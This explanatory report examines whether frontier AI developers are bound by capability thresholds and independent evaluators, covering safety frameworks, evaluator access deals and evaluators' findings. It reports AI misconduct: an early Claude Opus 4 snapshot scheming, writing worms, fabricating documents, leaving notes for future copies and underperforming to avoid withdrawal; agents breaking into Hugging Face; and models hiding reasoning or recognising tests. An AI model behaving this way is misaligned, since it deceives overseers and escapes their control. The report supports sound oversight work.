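# Do frontier AI developers follow capability thresholds set by independent evaluators?

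## What would it mean for an outside evaluator to bind an AI developer?

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model that triggers a required response from the company developing it. Depending on the threshold, the company must add safeguards, withhold the model or stop work on it. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, restricting access to it, and guarding its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that states the company's thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them.

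An independent evaluator is a public or private organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. An embedded evaluator is one whose staff work inside the company with access to internal systems. Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

A threshold binds a developer when someone else can enforce it and the developer faces consequences for violating it. No independent evaluator appears to have that power over a frontier model today, so this section examines which elements of a binding threshold exist.

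METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published one that December. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment as an "if-then commitment". If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs more time to implement them. His example was a model able to talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and could store it only if terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Sixteen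 companies agreed to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine with capability thresholds, which each company set for itself, and eight with conditions for halting development. Karnofsky thought regulators might one day enforce such commitments, but most discussion at the time concerned voluntary ones, and Anthropic (2026) still called its policy voluntary in February 2026.

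### A threshold in full

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws, of every severity level, in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For a model that reaches only High, OpenAI must have security controls, plus safeguards before external release or large-scale internal use.

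The text dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. A few weeks later, OpenAI applied the same two cybersecurity conditions to its new model, Astra.

Developers and regulators also use compute thresholds and risk thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares them with capability thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. It is easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, so the Forum regards it as a first filter at best. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators use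 one when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI has no comparable record of past failures for estimating the odds. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two and are the most common kind in safety frameworks. They create a difficulty for outsiders because a capability finding depends on how hard the tester worked to get the model to show the ability.

### Four powers

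Any capability threshold involves four powers: setting it, measuring the model against it, declaring that the model has crossed it, and ordering what happens next. OpenAI holds all four under its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's staff write threat models, which describe how an AI system could lead to severe harm, and derive the thresholds from them. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, approves the threat models. OpenAI starts measuring with automated tests and may go on to "deep dives", which can include work by outside evaluators. It brings in outsiders to test a model's capabilities only if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

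Test scores seldom settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so someone has to make that judgment. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that the model had reached that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen that material in training, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. OpenAI itself judged that these results together met one of the threshold's two conditions.

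The last power works similarly. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI concluded that its own safeguards reduced Astra's risk enough for release, with the most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still lists the advisory group and board committee as the reviewers of such decisions.

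An arrangement can be independent in only one of these powers. If a government institute runs the tests and hands the results to the developer, measurement is independent, but the developer still chooses the threshold, interprets the results and decides on release. In California's Senate Bill 53, the outside element is instead a legal requirement. The passage that METR quotes requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developer sets the thresholds in that framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also has its signatories define their own risk tiers, and requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

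Measurement can also be only partly independent. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the company's management, to request external review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the trust must approve them.

Thresholds could also be set outside a single company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now presents a table of capability thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, goes further and proposes shared thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards suffice. It favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. It names no outside body to set or enforce them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI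 προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report drawing on TechCrunch, OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. A shared threshold on these terms would still rely on each developer to report its own results.

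A developer may be able to avoid even an order from outside. Some systems of limits include an objection procedure, which lets a party formally contest a limit or exempt itself from it.

### Adoption and compliance

If an outside body recommends a limit, its recommendation is the scientific advice. The adopted limit is the one the decision-maker then puts in force, which may differ from the advice. Compliance means conduct that stays within the adopted limit, so a developer can comply with a limit that departs from the advice or exceed one that matches it.

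In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests models on a dangerous task and advises developers to add safeguards once a model succeeds in 20% of attempts. One developer sets its threshold at 40% instead. If its next model succeeds in 30% of attempts, the developer can add no new safeguards and still comply fully with its own rule, even though the model is 10 percentage points past the level at which the evaluator advised adding them.

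If *a* is the advised limit, *L* the adopted limit and *x* the model's score, the excess over the advice splits into two parts:

*x* − *a* = (*L* − *a*) + (*x* − *L*)

With the numbers above, 10 = 20 + (−10). The 20 is the gap between the adopted limit and the advice. The −10 measures compliance, and it is negative because the model stayed 10 points under the adopted limit. An auditor who looked only at compliance would find nothing wrong, even though the model was 10 points over the advised limit.

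If the model scores 15%, it is under both limits. Neither limit has required the developer to act, so its good record is little evidence of its willingness to obey. If the model scores 45%, it is over both limits, and a developer that adds safeguards may simply be following its own rule. An observer could not tell whether the evaluator's advice had any influence. The informative case is one in which the developer adopts the evaluator's 20% limit, its model scores 30%, and it adds safeguards that it would otherwise have done without.

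Whether a limit binds a developer also depends on who runs the test. Suppose a developer adopts the advised 20% limit but runs the test itself, with weaker tools, and gets a score of 18% where the evaluator would have gotten 30%. The developer complies on paper, but no safeguards follow. This need not involve bad faith, since OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer that sets its own limit can also revise it, as Anthropic has done with some of its thresholds over eight versions of its policy, so a compliance record means little without the history of the limit.

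### Who experts think should hold these powers

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists who should set thresholds. They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. In September and October 2024, 166 of them took part, rating 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and 126 to 128 people answered those about who should set thresholds.

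| Who should set thresholds? | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders, including governments, companies, academia and civil society | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest of all 98 statements. The statement that external actors should be able to verify thresholds scored highest (1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). Participants preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state actors (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a model has exceeded a threshold, a task that combines measuring with declaring.

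These are opinions about what should happen, from a sample that the researchers call suggestive rather than authoritative. Only about a fifth of participants who gave a sector worked in the private sector. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have nudged people towards approving of them. A parallel public consultation drew 45 participants, many of whom wanted thresholds to be set with expert assessment and input from a broad range of stakeholders.

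Participants supported stopping a developer less strongly than checking on it. They agreed that thresholds should be enforceable (1.46), though Schuett and colleagues warn that some may have read "enforceable" as describing the threshold itself and others as calling for legal powers. The proposal that a company pause when it cannot put adequate mitigations in place scored 0.83. Using capability thresholds to decide whether development should pause scored 0.50 and was among the statements on which participants disagreed most. Private-sector participants gave less support than everyone else to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 versus 1.33).

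## What power do independent evaluators have inside AI companies today?

As of late 2026, no independent evaluator working with a frontier developer can set a capability threshold or stop a release, but evaluators do have access inside the companies. Anthropic has given METR employees desks, laptops and access to its internal systems, and OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations narrower access. Some evaluators are also allowed to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, which gives them informal influence.

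The table below shows which of the four powers each arrangement gives the evaluator. Apollo Research and Transluce test models for deception and similar behaviour, Goodfire studies the computations inside models, and SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit. The last two rows cover the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which are government bodies.

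| Evaluator | Set a threshold | Measure the model | Declare a crossing | Order a response or stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (top tier) | No | Yes, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Can publish its view without approval | No |
| Anthropic's middle tier | No | Yes, with less information than METR | Can publish its view without approval | No |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio | No | Narrow reviews only | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish | No |
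| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No | Tests four agreed claims | Can publish conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No | Analyses models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | No |
| METR at OpenAI | No | Examines one large training run | Assesses misbehaviour, not a capability threshold | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can publish on released models only | No |
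| UK AISI | No | Tests models by agreement | Reports results; the developer draws the conclusion | No |
| CAISI | No | Tests models by agreement | Reports results; the developer draws the conclusion | No |

Even if METR wrote publicly that a Claude model had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, Anthropic would still decide whether to act.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Both companies' schemes originate in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September 2026. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. *Is METR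 A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Neither pledge gave evaluators a say over thresholds or releases. Amodei came closest by including the job of verifying commitments, since an evaluator who checks whether a company follows its own safety framework must judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

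Later that month, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works and problems get fixed. It also agrees to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are operating as intended. An independent committee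 of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Under the accord, an outside evaluator checks a company's controls, but the signatories set no capability threshold. Each company picks its own evaluator, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The company's internal team and board committee, not the evaluator, are responsible for making sure problems get fixed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it is not legally enforceable. The signatories left open the possibility of turning its terms into law later.

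### METR inside Anthropic

METR used to have much less access than it has now. In an older statement, it wrote that its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude should not be considered an audit of either model. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its results to inform deployment decisions. In the GPT-4 tests, the evaluators could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a specific purpose) and never had access to the final version.

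By early 2026, access had improved. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR (2026) ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the working text that a model produces before it answers. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but it still relied on material that Anthropic chose to provide. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that material included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

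The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October go further. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. The company argues that it cannot show everything to the public because some of the material is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so it wants evaluators to see the material and publish reasoned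 conclusions about the risks.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic cannot veto a finding, but it can require METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the material itself.

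News reports differ on those exceptions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists them as grounds for redaction, while CNA's fuller report describes customer data, privileged information and model architecture as entirely off limits to METR. The difference matters because METR can object much more easily to the redaction of material it has read than to the omission of material it has never seen.

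METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of the scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after that review. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic describes all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage.

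The right to publish was the hard part of the negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had published a proposal asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

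Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was too small, too close to the company socially, and had no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. The October terms weaken part of his case, since METR can now publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, but they do not address his point about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom banking regulators station inside large banks, but those inspectors work for an agency with legal powers over the bank. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and the reported terms do not oblige Anthropic to act on what METR finds.

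### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. The news became public in early October, and the dispute was about what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

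Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, gave a similar account. He wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Both men feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR.

OpenAI's research leaders denied that the decision to fire the three researchers had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in their open letter, and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors.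 Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes The Wall Street Journal, whose sources said the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Both sides' accounts involve the handling of information, and the two researchers' accounts centre on contact with evaluators. OpenAI has not made public what the three shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished them for leaking or for being candid. The effect on evaluators may be the same either way. In a post quoted by CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. This is one dismissed employee's report of private conversations. But evaluators rely on staff to point out what the documents leave out, and staff who fear for their jobs are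 less likely to do so.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its embedded assessments on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They are to receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

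Apollo has the most detailed task. It will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
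- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo can query OpenAI's checkpoints and inspect relevant code, datasets and training results, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it makes the company look bad. The same rule applies to redactions in Apollo's two planned reports.

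Conversations with staff come under a stricter rule. Apollo may speak with employees whom OpenAI has selected, and it can suggest others. It cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its errors. Apollo can report this, subject to redaction, if it finds the same thing in the training records. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but readers probably won't learn what the engineer said.

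Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff will work on site at OpenAI and review the tests it uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. The staff will have privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to raw chains of thought, past transcripts and safety documentation. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

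Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, so the public cannot learn of its findings about a model before OpenAI releases it. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redaction to the committee, but the committee has no stated duty to follow Transluce's advice.

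METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Within the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. METR wrote then that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

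Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training and help debug them. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which would make Goodfire more like a specialist supplier than an inspector.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access to OpenAI is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list gets in touch, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Mother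 Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what the assessors investigate.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the announcement does not mention Altman's much stronger promise of 12 September.

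The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, and it has no obvious reason to understate the terms it negotiated. OpenAI's point about missing standards is fair, but Anthropic, which had made the same point in September, gave METR broader access a month later. The OpenAI agreements still improve on the company's earlier practice. When METR and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had six days on site over three visits.

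| | Altman's pledge | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Close to that of internal risk teams | Selected models, records and systems, by task |
| Talking to staff | Not specified | Encouraged by Anthropic | Approved employees, in Apollo's case |
| Publication | Not specified | No prior approval; narrow redactions | Redactions; extra limits on staff statements (Apollo) and internal-only models (Transluce) |

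### Testing by government institutes

AISI and CAISI also test models by agreement with their developers. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, made voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. In 2024, it and the UK's AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment, as FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported. They examined the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and published the results. Neither the agreements nor the test gave the institutes the power to hold back the model's release.

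OpenAI has described the institutes' role in similar terms. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company wrote that it worked with the British and American institutes and with private evaluators "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". It gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. This was better access than METR's predecessor had to GPT-4, but the tests were still an addition to OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* likewise describes independent evaluations as a supplement to those under its Preparedness Framework.

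### Three levels of access

Access limits how well an evaluator can measure a model, and until recently evaluators and companies had no common way to describe it. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed one in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about it and time to study it, which ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. They also define three access levels and match each to a phrase in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means.

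| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the EU code | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the outputs, sometimes with chains of thought | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to words | Substantial | "The state of the art" | Significant jumps in capability |
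| AL3 | White-box: see all internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The phrase "best practice" is misleading here because it is applied to the lowest level of access. With black-box access alone, an evaluator can miss a dangerous ability that would show up after fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Giving evaluators more access raises the risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time, but the researchers think companies can probably manage both with safeguards that other industries already use.

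The new agreements do not fit neatly into these levels. Transluce has up to 30 working days and plenty of internal documentation, but its announced access to the models is mostly running them and reading their chains of thought, which Charnock and colleagues would class as black-box. Goodfire studies model internals, which is closer to white-box access, but its findings go mainly to OpenAI. METR sees a great deal at Anthropic, but Anthropic withholds at least some details of architecture.

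The levels also don't measure evaluators' authority. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 when a deployment decision depends on the evaluation, but none of the agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI makes a release depend on an outside evaluator's result.

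## What have developers done when outside evaluators raised concerns?

Outside evaluators cannot stop a release, so they depend on the developer to act on their findings. In the few public cases, developers have retrained a model, corrected their risk reports and fixed flaws in their safeguards. None of these cases shows a developer delaying or cancelling a release because an outside evaluator objected.

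The table below marks a concern as "followed" if the developer did what the evaluator advised or fixed the reported problem, and as "not followed" if the developer went ahead against the advice. "Unknown" means that public documents don't show which happened.

| Case | Finding or advice | What the developer did | Who could verify it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo on an early Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Do not deploy it, internally or externally | Anthropic changed the training and released a later version | Anthropic | Unknown |
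| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft of the review | Anthropic corrected a claim about training and revised the report; 3 significant and 9 minor issues remained | METR, which read the drafts | Partly followed |
| METR on the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Weak evidence on several points; advice to run new tests and monitor more | Anthropic revised the report, which resolved 2 significant and 6 minor issues | METR, which read both versions | Partly followed |
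| METR on Anthropic's automated R&D report (May 2026) | The evidence did not support the conclusion | Anthropic planned revisions, but METR's main criticism stood | METR | Partly followed |
| Outside testers on OpenAI's safeguards (before launches) | Ways around the safeguards | OpenAI says it fixed flaws and tested again | OpenAI and the testers | Followed, by OpenAI's account |
| UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | The model attacked forbidden targets in simulations | OpenAI disclosed the finding and released the model | AISI and OpenAI | Unknown, since no advice on release is public |

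No case clearly shows a developer releasing a model version that an outside evaluator had publicly advised against releasing. Apollo advised against deploying Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic released a different version from the one Apollo had tested.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Anthropic included Apollo's summary in the system card published with the finished model that May. Apollo found more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. The snapshot could also score badly on purpose when it found out that a high score would lead to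 its withdrawal.

Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, either inside Anthropic or to the public, because it schemed so often when deception was useful. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic largely accepted the findings. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour, and it called the increase over the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, the instructions that a company using the model gives it at the start of a conversation. It also pointed out that Apollo had told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests and had not used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, honest assistant in any of them.

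While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the only cause, and it had to make several changes to its training to fix the problem. Anthropic says the final model very rarely obeyed such prompts.

The release of that final model does not show whether Anthropic followed Apollo's advice, which was about the early snapshot. Anthropic already knew about the problem and was still training the model, so it might have held back the snapshot even if it had never heard from Apollo. Apollo also advised against using the snapshot internally, and Anthropic did not mention in its reply whether staff kept using it.

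It is also unclear whether Apollo would have objected to the final model. Suppose Apollo would advise against deploying any model that schemes in more than 10% of its tests, and the early snapshot schemed in 40%. If the final model schemed in 5%, Anthropic fixed the problem Apollo had warned about, but if it schemed in 20%, Anthropic released a model that Apollo would also have advised against. Only repeating the tests could show which happened, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Anthropic believed, mainly from its own automated audits of similar scenarios, that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

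A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a "strange choice" not to hire Apollo again for the final tests. The commenter thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable steps against them.

For METR's later *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic let METR's staff talk to Apollo about the early snapshot. Anthropic also gave METR evidence about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early snapshots, and about how well its changes had worked. METR concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. This gives some outside support to Anthropic's view of the final model, but it came five months after the release.

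### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In that review and two others in 2026, METR examined documents in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk. The models were already in use, so METR could challenge Anthropic's arguments but could not affect the decision to release.

The 2025 review contains the clearest example of an outside evaluator changing a developer's mind about its own model. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. A model punished for writing about cheating may learn to keep cheating without writing about it, and anyone monitoring its chain of thought would then see nothing wrong.

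Anthropic first replied that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the pressure in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. METR had also recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure, and it found Anthropic's suggested steps toward this promising.

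An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. The drop slightly understates how much Anthropic changed, because some of the remaining issues were new. METR still thought that Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested without mentioning this in its reasoning, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. METR managed to interview only one employee to check the company's written answers, and it could not directly verify some of Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training.

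METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. METR began its official review on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. On 3 March Anthropic sent back a revised report, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the dropped issues was that Anthropic had traced the risk of dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning, when such goals could also arise in other stages of training.

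Two larger disagreements remained. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's tests as artificial, and that Anthropic had not studied how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of work on its tools. Five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

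METR recommended tests that could rule out dangerous abilities more rigorously than a small survey. It also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. The review records that Anthropic revised its report but not whether it carried out these recommendations, so outsiders can see only part of its response. Rewriting a report takes far fewer resources than running new experiments or monitoring nearly ten times as much activity.

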